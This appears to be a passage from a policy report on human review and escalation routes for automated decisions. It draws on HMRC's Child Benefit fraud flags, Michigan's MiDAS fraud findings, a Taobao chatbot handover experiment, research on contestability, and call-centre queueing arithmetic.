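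The UK's "solely automated" test also lets an organisation avoid the duty to offer a review by putting a person into the process before the decision. If that person's involvement is genuine, this may be an improvement. If it is superficial but the organisation calls it meaningful, the people affected get neither a careful decision nor a review, and they may have to bring a complaint or a court case to prove that the involvement was superficial. A right to review any decision with serious effects, whoever or whatever made it, would remove the incentive to add a person just to avoid the duty. The bookkeeper would also not have to find out how long an official had looked at her file.

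## Whether a human reviewer improves the outcome

Laws on human review are based on the assumption that a reviewer helps. A reviewer might make the result more accurate or make the person affected feel better treated, and either can happen without the other.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government software. Twenty restrict decisions by software alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared what these policies expect of reviewers with research on how people use software, and concluded that the vast majority of the research suggests people can't reliably provide that oversight.

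One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead to errors of commission, such as an officer pursuing the bookkeeper because of a flag even though the probate letter explaining the money is in the file. It can also lead to errors of omission, such as a clinician passing over a worrying referral because the chatbot didn't tag it "high risk". Errors of omission are harder to discover because nobody complains about a missing flag. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

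But people don't always defer to software. American judges regularly overrule tools that estimate a defendant's risk, usually for the worse. They often detain people the software recommended releasing, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Reviewers therefore need to disagree in the right cases, not just more often. Green mentions a more hopeful example, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

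Working conditions can make careful review impossible even for a reviewer with good judgement. An officer with 100 flags to clear in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each. If the screen shows only a score, the officer can only accept it or guess. The staff who suspended Child Benefit in 2025 had little more than a travel record to go on. Some reviewers need a manager's approval to reject the software's result but not to accept it, which makes accepting it easier.

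Fear of blame probably also discourages officials from clearing people the software has flagged. If someone they clear is later caught committing fraud, they have to explain the decision, whereas an official who followed the software can cite its result. The same fear might explain why judges overrule software mainly to detain people, since a crime by a released defendant is more likely to make the news than an unnecessary detention.

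Green's second objection is that human oversight makes poor software easier to adopt. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to justify both the software and the proposed oversight in writing, with evidence that the oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the tool.

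This is a strong case against relying on a reviewer to make up for bad software. It applies less to a reviewer who phones the taxpayer and learns about an inheritance, because much of Green's evidence is about whether people can recognise a bad prediction. He also doubts the value of reviews on request, partly because people must ask for them after the harm has begun and many don't know how. That objection is about access and timing, so a good review could still help those who get one.

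### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare comparison between cases that a computer decided alone and cases that also went to an investigator. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits. It later reviewed all the fraud penalties from this period that people had not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

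| Original decision | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency overturned 43,928 findings, or about 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Many accounts give a higher error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), but the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) was still using it. The 85% figure is better because it covers every unappealed finding that the computer made alone.

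Some people still owed money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. That distinction matters to someone accused of lying, and wage records alone can't show whether the person intended fraud.

Investigators may not have caused the halving of the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. The table also counts only cases that ended in a penalty, so it leaves out every flag that an investigator dismissed. Suppose that 85 of every 100 flags sent to investigators were wrong, and that investigators dismissed only wrong ones. To bring the error rate down to 44%, they would have had to dismiss about 73 of the 85 wrong flags, leaving 12 wrong findings and 15 correct ones. But if the flags sent to them were more reliable than the rest, they may have dismissed hardly any.

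The investigators probably helped, but these figures don't show how much. It is clearer that they didn't help enough, because about 9,900 of the reversed findings had been referred to an investigator.

By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 fraud findings with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, according to its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter. As in Australia's Robodebt scheme, this could make earlier wages look like undeclared income. An investigator who relied on the same averages would have reached the same wrong conclusion.

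The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging wages across weeks. In its review, the agency reversed findings based on the averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages. Dropping the averaging at the start would have prevented more errors than adding investigators, and no claimant would have had to ask for a review.

The reviews also came too late to prevent much of the harm. By August 2017, when the agency announced $20.8 million in refunds, the oldest cases were almost four years old. State senator Jim Ananich said some families had gone bankrupt and marriages had ended. People who sued waited nearly nine years for a separate $20 million settlement, according to the Ford School.

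### When a worker takes over from a chatbot

Evidence on how people feel about human intervention comes from online shopping, where the stakes are lower but companies can run large experiments. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in customer service on Taobao, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. For 17 days, 302 workers supervised an AI system that handled some of their chats, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The study covers 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the AI was introduced.

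The AI could handle only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. In those chats, it shortened conversations by about 15% but lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The main analysis showed no clear change in how often customers came back about the same problem within seven days. Workers who supervised the AI received slightly higher ratings (by 0.09 points) for the chats they still handled themselves, apparently because they could give those customers more attention.

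The AI could pass a chat to the worker supervising it when one algorithm detected a request the AI couldn't handle, or when another detected signs of frustration or doubt. The worker could also step in before either algorithm did. The researchers matched each supervised chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone, based on the customer's first message, the type of problem, and details of the customer and worker.

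| What happened | Chats | Length | Customers returning within seven days | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm escalated a technical problem | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm escalated because of the customer's mood | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
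| AI finished the chat alone | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

(The researchers analysed the logarithm of chat length and read the results directly as percentages, which is inaccurate for large changes. The table gives the exact conversions, so a few figures differ from the paper's.)

When a worker took over because the AI had reached its technical limits, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start, although the chat took about a fifth longer. When the algorithm brought in a worker because the customer was upset, the results were much worse, and more customers had to come back.

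Workers also made less effort in chats with upset customers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 in the technical cases. They asked fewer useful questions, offered less specific solutions and took less initiative. But an AI model that graded the transcripts rated their empathy about the same, at 1.71 on a three-point scale compared with 1.73 in the technical cases.

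Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on conversations that seemed beyond repair. Pay may have contributed too. Alibaba paid workers a quality bonus for the chats that only people could handle, but paid for the AI's chats by number alone, so workers earned nothing extra for winning back an angry customer in those chats.

The comparison probably exaggerates the damage from a late handover. The upset group included only customers who had become upset or doubtful, while many of the matched customers will have stayed calm. Some of the upset customers would also have lost patience with a person. Few customers left ratings, so the 0.93-point drop is based on 446 of them.

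Workers who took over on their own initiative did better than those called to upset customers, and usually stepped in much earlier. The researchers think stepping in earlier helped because customers were less frustrated. This is plausible, but workers chose which chats to enter and may have picked those they could resolve. An experiment randomizing the time of handover would be a better test.

### What carries over to illness or accusation

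The most useful lesson for a health service or tax authority is to bring in a person when the software can't handle a case, before the user gets angry. A triage chatbot could pass someone to staff when their answers don't fit its questions, and HMRC could do the same when a taxpayer's explanation doesn't fit an online form. The staff member also needs enough time to solve the problem and some reason to try, especially if the user is already upset.

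The result for upset customers applies less well to mental health chatbots. On Taobao, the AI's failure often caused the frustration. Someone in crisis may be distressed from the first message, so the software could bring in a person immediately. That person may also be better prepared. Clinicians train to work with distress, while the Taobao workers were freelancers who followed standard procedures and handled about three chats at a time. A crisis worker might not withdraw from an upset person as the Taobao workers did, although an exhausted one could.

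Customer ratings are also a poor measure of success in a crisis. A person might resent a handover that kept them safe, or be grateful to a chatbot that kept them talking when they needed urgent care.

The first official an accused taxpayer reaches may be the one who suspects them, whereas the worker who takes over a Taobao chat is there to help. The letter notifying the taxpayer can itself cause distress, so the earliest useful intervention is to check the flag properly before sending the letter. The Taobao experiment doesn't test this because customers contacted the company first.

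### Whether an appeal makes a decision feel fairer

A right of appeal might make people feel better treated even if they never use it, but experiments have produced mixed results. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios describe a large online experiment on automated decisions to remove social media content. They tested whether different forms of appeal changed how fair, accountable and trustworthy people thought the decisions were. None of the forms made the decisions seem fairer.

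In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) separated three things that organisations often offer together: an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. They showed 267 people a story about Kim, whose bank had rejected an online loan application. Some versions explained the rejection, some had a human overseeing the software, and some let Kim contest the result. The loan was for either a holiday or a home.

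Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and a right to contest made them rate the process as fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the process seemed. The researchers calculated that their data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. They also found no sign that oversight mattered more for the home loan than for the holiday loan, whereas the 2022 British study found that people wanted a human more when the stakes were higher.

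This is some evidence against the idea that adding a person to the process will reassure the public. But the person in the story checked only the decisions that the software was unsure about, so participants may not have believed that anyone had looked at Kim's application. A refused home loan is also less threatening than an accusation of fraud, and the participants had no loan of their own at stake.

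In open-ended answers, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already included some. Some wanted a person to handle borderline cases, and others wanted Kim to be able to talk to a bank employee. They seem to have wanted a person Kim could reach, which supervision behind the scenes doesn't provide.

A right to contest evidently helped, but on average participants still thought Kim had too little say. They rated how far Kim had a voice in the process from −3 to +3. The average was −1.84 without the right, and −0.81 or −0.65 with it, depending on its form. The story ended before Kim used the right, so the experiment measured the effect of being offered an appeal, not how someone feels after an appeal fails.

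A later study by some of the same researchers, in a setting closer to tax enforcement, was more favourable to human involvement. For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who rented out holiday homes, then asked 223 people to judge how a city might detect illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with AI was more capable and better intentioned than AI alone, and there were signs that they also thought it more honest. Those who thought the decision-maker capable and honest tended to think the process fair.

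A human reviewer seems to make a process feel fairer if people believe the reviewer is competent and honest. An organisation that only says "a human oversees our system" gives them little reason to believe either. It would do better to explain what the reviewer checks and what they can change.

### Missing facts or only comfort

People may have a reason beyond comfort to want a human reviewer, even if reviewers often add nothing to accuracy. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest that people want control over the process because it gives them a better chance of a good result, and that a human reviewer seems easier to influence than a machine. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers.

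A taxpayer can legitimately influence an officer by supplying facts, such as those in a probate letter, but may also influence the officer by being charming or threatening to call a newspaper. If reviewers respond to charm, articulate people will do better than frightened ones with the same evidence. An organisation that wants fair reviews should therefore make it easy to submit facts and require reviewers to record which facts changed the result.

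New facts changed some results in Michigan. In 15% of the reversals in the interim report, affecting about 1,030 people, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency contacted the claimant and learned something it hadn't known. In another 7.5%, the agency had received relevant information after its original decision but considered it only during the review. Administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency's decisions that reached them on appeal in the year to September 2016. According to the agency, people often presented facts at these hearings that it had not seen before.

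A recent mathematical model helps to show when a person can add something. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, consider a decision that depends on several factors, each of which an AI has already assessed. Human attention is expensive, so an organisation can ask a person about only some of them. In a simple version of the model, the value of asking about one factor is:

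Value of asking = β² × Var(H⊥)

H⊥ is the part of the person's judgement that can't be predicted from the AI's assessments. Var(H⊥) measures how much that part varies between cases, and β measures how strongly it is related to the correct outcome. If either is zero, there is no point in asking the person. An officer who judges the same bank data in the same way as the software adds nothing, however long the review takes. The bookkeeper's inheritance rates highly on both measures, because the software has no data on it and it may settle the case.

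The model also implies that disagreement between people and software is a poor reason to involve a human reviewer. If the software rates everyone's risk too high by the same amount, the organisation can subtract that amount without consulting anyone. A reviewer is more useful where the software gives similar ratings to cases that a human would tell apart.

Tan and colleagues tested the model on up to 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference. They predicted a paper's average review score about as well with human judgements on three of ten aspects as with judgements on all ten. But they took those judgements from existing reviews with the help of AI, and no reviewer answered a request during the test. The study supports asking people selectively, but it doesn't show that the method would work for tax or health.

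An organisation learns some facts only if someone there is willing to hear them. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended when it had a "real name" policy, and who had a good idea why. Someone in his position can easily prove their name, but the proof helps only if it reaches a reviewer who can restore the account.

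In other cases, a human mainly offers reassurance. When Taobao's AI finished a chat alone, customers were no more likely to return with the same problem than those served by a worker, but they rated the chat 0.86 points lower. The researchers attribute the lower ratings to the AI's style of communication.

That difference may not justify the cost of a worker for a shop, but it could in mental health care, because feeling understood may be part of what helps someone recover. A tax authority needs to be more careful with reassurance, because a taxpayer who feels better after a friendly call may put off sending the officer new evidence or lodging an appeal while the 30-day limit continues to run.

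## What an escalation route needs in order to work

An escalation route has to work at every stage, from the first sign that a case needs a person to that person settling it, because a failure at any stage can make the rest useless. Researchers have tested some of the parts separately, but specifying a whole route still depends partly on judgement.

### From the first request to the remedy

A user should be able to ask for a person at any point, either with a button or by typing the request in ordinary words. A button on the first screen alone isn't enough, because people often don't know at the start that they will need a person. The system also needs to escalate without being asked when it detects danger or can't handle an answer. The Taobao experiment suggests that it is better to do this before the user gets angry.

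An escalation route that depends on a request can't protect someone who doesn't know that software has flagged them and an authority is about to stop their benefit. Before any step that could cause serious harm, an official should have to examine the case, even if nobody has asked for a review.

How quickly a human should respond depends on how fast the harm grows. Someone in a suicidal crisis needs an answer within minutes. A parent whose benefit has stopped might manage for a day or two, but not ten weeks. A taxpayer with a question about a check that hasn't cost them anything yet could wait a week, as long as no deadline passes. An honest estimate of the wait helps all of them decide whether to hold on, ask for a call back or look for help elsewhere.

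The person who answers should already have the chatbot conversation or the tax file. Someone who has just typed an account of abuse or bereavement may give up rather than tell it again. A short summary with the user's own words attached would spare them that. The user should be able to read the summary, correct it, since software may leave out the most important fact, and withhold parts of it. Someone who mentioned an affair while explaining their low mood may be happy for a nurse to know about the mood but nothing else.

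The person who answers also needs the authority to resolve the problem. A clinician who takes over a chat should be able to book an urgent assessment, and an official who hears about an inheritance should be able to close the check or get a quick decision from someone who can. For formal reviews, Abiri adds that reviewers need guaranteed access to the relevant information, including information about the system where the reasoning depended on it. Reviewers should have to respond to every substantial point, and the organisation under challenge shouldn't be able to choose which cases they hear.

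The organisation should leave the person's position unchanged during the review if it can. Otherwise, a family that wins after two months will already have suffered most of the harm. Continuing to pay Child Benefit for two children costs about £195 a month, which HMRC can try to recover later if the flag turns out to be right. Wrongly stopping the payments is the worse mistake, because backdated payments may not undo the harm to a family that depends on the money.

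If the organisation was wrong, it should put the person back where they would have been without the mistake. Abiri would include "make-whole measures" where appropriate, which for a Child Benefit family might mean refunding overdraft charges as well as making the missing payments. He also argues that silence should not count as a denial, so an authority that missed its own deadline would have to keep the case open.

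Some people need another way to reach a human. *AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) describes workshops with 40 people in Liverpool and Cambridge, who wanted public services to keep options without AI for those who don't use digital tools or would rather not deal with AI. One participant in Liverpool wanted something on paper to put in a file. HMRC already offers large print, audio and Braille, and a number for Text Relay, which lets deaf people type to an operator who speaks for them (letterhead of Marks, 2026). These help only if the deadline allows for them, so someone who has to request a Braille copy of a letter should get the full month from the day the copy arrives.

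### Enough to start a review, and enough to win one

An explanation has to give the person grounds to challenge the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two standards for such information. It meets the "triggering" standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the "overturn" standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They use the triggering standard to define contestability, which means providing information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked.

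The Child Benefit suspensions show why an authority should require less evidence to open a review than to change a result. Suppose HMRC writes to a parent that its records show a flight to Spain on 3 May and no return. The parent can answer at once that the family cancelled the trip. That answer isn't proof, but it raises a serious possibility of error and should be enough to start a review and keep the payments going. The airline's cancellation email would then be enough to close the case. In 2025 HMRC stopped the money first and asked for proof afterwards, so families had to prove the error before they got the protection that their first answer should have given them.

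Huang and Grote assume that software makes the whole decision. They point out that where an official has the final say, the person also needs to know how the official used the software's output, because the official might have made a poor decision from a good prediction, or the reverse. In HMRC's cases, the explanation would therefore have to cover both the record behind the flag and how the officer interpreted it.

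Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, propose three kinds of evidence that should be enough to overturn a decision. They judge each kind by the organisation's own aims. A tax authority wants to catch people who owe tax, so evidence that someone doesn't owe any should persuade it.

The clearest case is wrong data, as with the cancelled flight. If a correct record would have led the same system to a different decision, the decision should change. The bookkeeper's inheritance is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, a fact that the system never considered. Her interest did jump, and the flag was reasonable given the data the software had. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the best possible decision based on more evidence is, on average, wrong no more often than the best possible decision based on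 less. Officials and software don't always make the best use of evidence, but the result supports letting people add facts. Challenges that add facts tend to need a person, partly because an organisation rarely has a model that can weigh any document someone might send, so the two sides usually end up negotiating.

Their remaining kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models would flag the bookkeeper and 30 would not. If the data warrant a flag, 30 models are wrong about her, and if they don't, 70 are. Either way, a model picked at random from the group has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

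Chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that flag, share that do not)

Freiesleben and colleagues count disagreement among models as a ground for reversing a decision. It seems better suited to starting a review. A 30% chance of error is a strong reason to look again, but it is hard to see why it should clear someone when 70 out of 100 models agree on the flag. The case for clearing them would be stronger if the models were evenly split.

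The most common type of automatic explanation is the counterfactual, which describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "you would not have been flagged if your interest had been £2,000 lower". This doesn't help the bookkeeper, because the interest was real. Freiesleben and colleagues show that counterfactuals, even combined with sound intuitions about how similar people should be treated, can show at most that the model makes mistakes about someone like her. Huang and Grote add that many counterfactuals are usually true at once, so an organisation that wants to avoid a challenge can pick one that doesn't help the person make it.

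Huang and Grote suggest letting people choose changes to their data and test them on the model, a limited number of times. HMRC could hardly agree to that, because a fraudster could use the tests to find the threshold, but an independent reviewer might run them instead. For simple errors, it would be easier to show people their records and ask whether they are correct, as Huang and Grote also suggest. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records give the wrong ratio of debt to income. The bank could have avoided this by checking the record with her. HMRC could do the same with savings interest. Taxpayers already know how much interest they earned, so asking them to check the figure wouldn't reveal how HMRC weighs it.

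### A route out of a triage chatbot

Someone who opens a local NHS Talking Therapies website at eleven at night should see on the first screen how to reach a person, along with accurate staff hours. If nobody is on duty until nine, the page should give that time and offer a call in the morning. A button marked "talk to someone now" that leads to a recorded message is worse than no button, because the person may have used their remaining energy to press it. The software should announce a handover only after a member of staff has joined.

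Staff should normally contact the person only with their consent. During staffed hours, the person could choose between text and telephone, and decide how much of the conversation the clinician sees. Out of hours, they could choose a time for the call and say whether staff may leave a voicemail, which matters if they live with someone they are afraid of. The service should agree in advance what it will do if nobody picks up, such as trying twice more and then sending a text. Anyone who doesn't want a call should still be able to finish the referral.

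Immediate danger needs its own rule, and the service should explain it before the clinical questions begin, because many people who have had suicidal thoughts are wary of a human they didn't ask for. The rule might work as follows:

1. The chat shows the emergency and crisis numbers at once, and offers to connect the person to a crisis worker without making them leave the conversation.
2. The alert goes to a named clinician on duty, who has perhaps 15 minutes to acknowledge it. If nobody does, it passes automatically to a crisis team that works through the night.
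3. The clinician contacts the person, with the summary in front of them, and asks what is happening before deciding anything.
4. The clinician involves the emergency services without consent only if the danger seems immediate and no agreed plan would keep the person safe. Unless it would increase the danger, the clinician tells the person first.

The second step is probably the hardest. A small local service can't keep a clinician on duty every night for a few alerts, so it would need an agreement with a regional or national crisis service before it switched the chatbot on. If it can't get one, it should at least tell users that nobody will read their answers until morning.

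A low risk score should never remove the option to reach a person. One participant in Harris and colleagues' Cambridge workshop pointed out that someone with a drink problem may be in denial and leave it out of an online questionnaire, whereas a doctor might notice it face to face. Some people quit the chatbot before reaching the questions about danger. If they have given contact details and agreed to messages, the service could send one short text with the ways to get help. Anyone the chatbot directs elsewhere should be told why and be able to ask a clinician to review the decision. If the chatbot's assessment was wrong, the clinician should correct the risk tag as well as the appointment, because other staff may rely on the tag later.

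Several workshop participants were more uneasy about AI in mental health than in physical health, but some accepted that it might identify problems or point people to support during a long wait. This route would let a chatbot do both while users could still contact a human.

### A route for a fraud flag

A fraud flag allows more time than a crisis, and the authority controls when the harm begins. Most of the route can therefore come before anyone loses money:

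1. **Corroborate the flag.** An official compares it with records that could contradict it. For Child Benefit, these would include wages and perhaps school enrolment.
2. **Ask before suspending.** The letter names the record that raised the question, states what HMRC concluded from it, and asks whether it is right.
3. **Name an official with authority.** The letter gives a direct way to reach someone who can close the case.
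4. **Hold payments and penalties steady.** Benefits continue, HMRC adds no penalty, and the time limit for an appeal stops running while the official considers the answer.
5. **Set a deadline for both sides.** The person gets at least a month. HMRC also has a fixed time to reply, and if it misses the date, a senior official takes over and the payments continue.
6. **Give reasons and a second look.** Someone who took no part in the decision reviews it on request, with the whole file.
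7. **Correct the source data.** The correction reaches the database that caused the error, and staff search for other people with the same fault in their records.

Checking other records would not be enough on its own. The employment check missed most of the eligible families in 2025, and no tax record would show why the bookkeeper's savings had grown. Asking the person first covers the cases that records can't settle. The relaunched Child Benefit checks already include parts of this route, such as the month's notice.

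A family that doesn't reply to a letter may have emigrated, or the letter may have gone to an old address. HMRC should try to reach them another way, such as by phone or text, before it stops a payment for lack of an answer. A second attempt takes very little work compared with restoring a payment after weeks of complaints.

Asking first can also warn a real fraudster, who may move money or destroy records. That justifies exceptions, but HMRC should have to justify each one. A senior official could approve an immediate suspension if there is specific evidence of deliberate fraud, not just a gap in someone's travel records, and then reconsider it within days.

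Authorities often neglect the last step, correcting the source record, because the case is already closed. But if the Home Office still has a record of a family leaving on a flight they never took, the next search may flag them again. The family shouldn't have to chase the correction through two departments. HMRC received the wrong data, so it should report the error to the Home Office and confirm to the family that the record has been corrected.

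### Why a small shortage causes a long wait

All of this depends on someone being free to answer. Suppose a helpline receives 120 calls an hour, and each takes ten minutes on average. That is 1,200 minutes of talking, exactly what 20 staff can supply in an hour. But 20 staff aren't enough, because calls don't arrive at even intervals. Sometimes several people ring together and have to queue, and at other times advisers sit idle. Staff have no spare time to make up for those idle minutes, so the queue keeps growing.

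Call centres estimate waits with the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang. It starts from the workload, a, which is the number of calls per hour multiplied by their average length in hours. Here that is 120 × 1/6, or 20. With N staff, the chance that a caller has to wait at all is:

C = [aᴺ/N! × N/(N − a)] ÷ [(sum of aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to N − 1) + aᴺ/N! × N/(N − a)]

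The average wait follows from it:

Average wait = C × average call length ÷ (N − a)

| Staff | Share of time spent on calls | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | Everyone, eventually | Grows without limit |
| 21 | 95% | 76% | 7.6 minutes |
| 22 | 91% | 57% | 2.8 minutes |
| 23 | 87% | 42% | 1.4 minutes |
| 24 | 83% | 30% | 45 seconds |
| 25 | 80% | 21% | 25 seconds |

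The wait depends heavily on N − a, the number of staff beyond the bare minimum. Going from 21 staff to 24 adds only 14% to the workforce but raises that margin from one person to four. If three of the 24, an eighth of the staff, are off sick, the average wait rises from 45 seconds to more than seven minutes.

Extra demand has the same effect as missing staff. If 24 staff receive 132 calls an hour instead of 120, the average wait rises to 2.9 minutes, nearly four times as long. At 144 calls an hour, they have no spare capacity. The same is true at 120 calls an hour if each lasts 12 minutes instead of ten, which may happen when callers are upset or have had to explain everything from the beginning.

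Small services need proportionately more spare capacity to keep waits short. A line that receives 12 ten-minute calls an hour has enough work to keep two people busy full time. With three staff, callers wait 4.4 minutes on average. A fourth brings the average under a minute, but staff then spend half their time waiting for calls. This is a good reason for local mental health services to share a line at night.

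The formula assumes that calls arrive at random, that their lengths vary widely and that nobody hangs up. In practice, some callers hang up, which shortens the queue for everyone else. A badly understaffed service may therefore report a tolerable average wait, because the people who would have waited longest gave up.

Too many false flags can overwhelm an escalation route. At ten minutes each, calls about the Child Benefit suspensions grew from 22 hours a week to 534 within six weeks. People with urgent problems had to compete with thousands of callers who would have had no reason to ring if HMRC had checked its flags. Callers who can't get through try again, and staff under pressure may cut conversations short, which leads more people to ring again.

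The people who decide the cases face the same problem. Dunton reports that the 15 investigators who ran the 2024 pilot each opened about six enquiries a week. HMRC was bringing in 180 new staff for its wider work on Child Benefit and childcare fraud. Even if all 180 had worked only on the travel data, each would have had 29 new cases in the week when HMRC opened the most enquiries.

### Whether anyone can afford it

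No public service could offer everyone a conversation. LBC's *HMRC dealing with older tax debts which are harder to collect* reports that 8.2 million taxpayers owed HMRC money at the end of 2025/26. A ten-minute call to each would take almost 1.4 million hours, or a year's full-time work for about 900 people who did nothing else. Many of the calls would also be pointless, because taxpayers settle nearly half of new debts within a month.

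That is a sound objection to giving everyone human contact, but it is weaker against a route that people can use when they need it, because most won't use it. People who raise the objection also tend to leave out the time callers spend waiting. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC's customers spent a total of 798 years on hold in 2022/23, or about seven million hours. None of that time appears as a cost in HMRC's accounts. In the helpline example, increasing staff from 21 to 24 adds a minute and a half of paid time per call and saves the average caller nearly seven minutes.

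The cheapest way to fund a good escalation route is to reduce the number of people who need it. In the first rollout, HMRC handled almost one call for every Child Benefit enquiry it opened, so each wrong flag that staff had caught beforehand would probably have saved a call as well as an enquiry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* recommends that HMRC decide how much risk it will accept and set up an efficient way for claimants to prove their eligibility. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* adds that HMRC should analyse how the risk of fraud and error varies between groups of claimants, so that it can target its checks better. That could reduce false flags but could also concentrate suspicion on particular groups, so HMRC would need to publish how often it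 was wrong about each group.

Putting the most serious cases first greatly shortens their wait and adds little to everyone else's, as long as the urgent group is small. Under the same assumptions, callers to the helpline with only 21 staff wait an average of 7.6 minutes when nobody has priority. If one caller in ten goes to the front of the queue, those callers wait an average of 24 seconds and everyone else waits 8.4 minutes. If half of all callers have priority, they still wait only 41 seconds, but the other half wait 14.5 minutes. A risk detector that raises too many false alarms, as triage tools with low thresholds do, would enlarge the priority group and make other callers wait longer.

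Severity should mean the harm a delay would cause. A person in danger comes first, followed by someone who has lost money they live on, and then someone about to miss a legal deadline. A wealthy company with a large disputed bill may matter more to the authority's revenue, but it can usually wait. A few questions at the start could sort callers, although some people will exaggerate and others, particularly those who are depressed or ashamed, will play down their trouble. Staff therefore need to be free to move someone up the queue after hearing them.

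Independent advisers can take on work that an authority's own staff do badly. Huang and Grote propose case workers with legal, statistical and practical knowledge, and compare them to a doctor seeing a patient with an unexplained headache. The patient knows the facts of their own life but not which ones matter. Similarly, the bookkeeper may not realise that a letter from a solicitor two years ago would settle her case. An adviser who doesn't work for the authority is also easier to confide in, since the authority may not want its errors found.

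But advisers cost money too, and if the authority doesn't pay for them, charities will have to. Huang and Grote accept that knowing how a system works may help people manipulate it, and that those who are already privileged are best placed to do so. Advisers also can't lift a suspension, so the proposal would work best if they could take well-prepared cases directly to the officials who can, without waiting in the general queue.

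Software can also take over routine work. LBC reports that the National Audit Office wants HMRC to make payment plans more automated, which could free staff to deal with older debts and taxpayers who don't engage. Participants in Harris and colleagues' workshops similarly wanted AI to take over paperwork in hospitals and schools so that staff could spend more time with people.

But the savings are smaller than they look. Suppose that half of the helpline's 120 calls are simple and take five minutes, and the other half are difficult and take 15. If software handles every simple call, the number of calls falls by half but the workload falls by only a quarter, from 20 people's work to 15. A manager who cut the staff from 24 to 12 because calls had halved would create a queue that never cleared, and everyone in it would have a difficult problem. Automation can free staff for human contact only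 if the organisation keeps enough of the saved time for that purpose.

### How to judge a route

An organisation that measures only revenue will tend to conclude that a harsh process works well. The National Audit Office found that HMRC's performance measures for the Child Benefit exercise focused on compliance outcomes. A few other figures would show whether an escalation route was working.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
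|---|---|---|
| Time to a person | From the first request or alert, including time spent with a chatbot, with a separate figure for the slowest tenth | People who give up disappear from the average |
| Abandoned contacts | Everyone who asked for a person and never reached one, by hour and channel | Some solved the problem themselves, so staff should ring a sample |
| Repeat contacts | People who come back about the same problem within a set time | Someone who has lost hope doesn't come back |
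| Decisions changed | The share of reviews that change the result, with the reason | A low share may mean good decisions or timid reviewers |
| Wrong flags | The share of all flags that prove wrong, including those staff dismiss early | Missed cases don't appear, so staff should also check some people without flags |
| Time to repair | From the start of the harm to the restored payment or the appointment | Cases that are still open drop out |

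The share of decisions changed is the easiest of these to misread. HMRC's figure of one third could mean that its officers make many mistakes, that reviewers are open-minded, or that mostly people with strong cases ask for a review. An independent team could separate these explanations by re-examining a random sample of decisions, including some that nobody challenged. If the sample contains many errors but reviews rarely change a decision, the reviewers are failing to correct mistakes.

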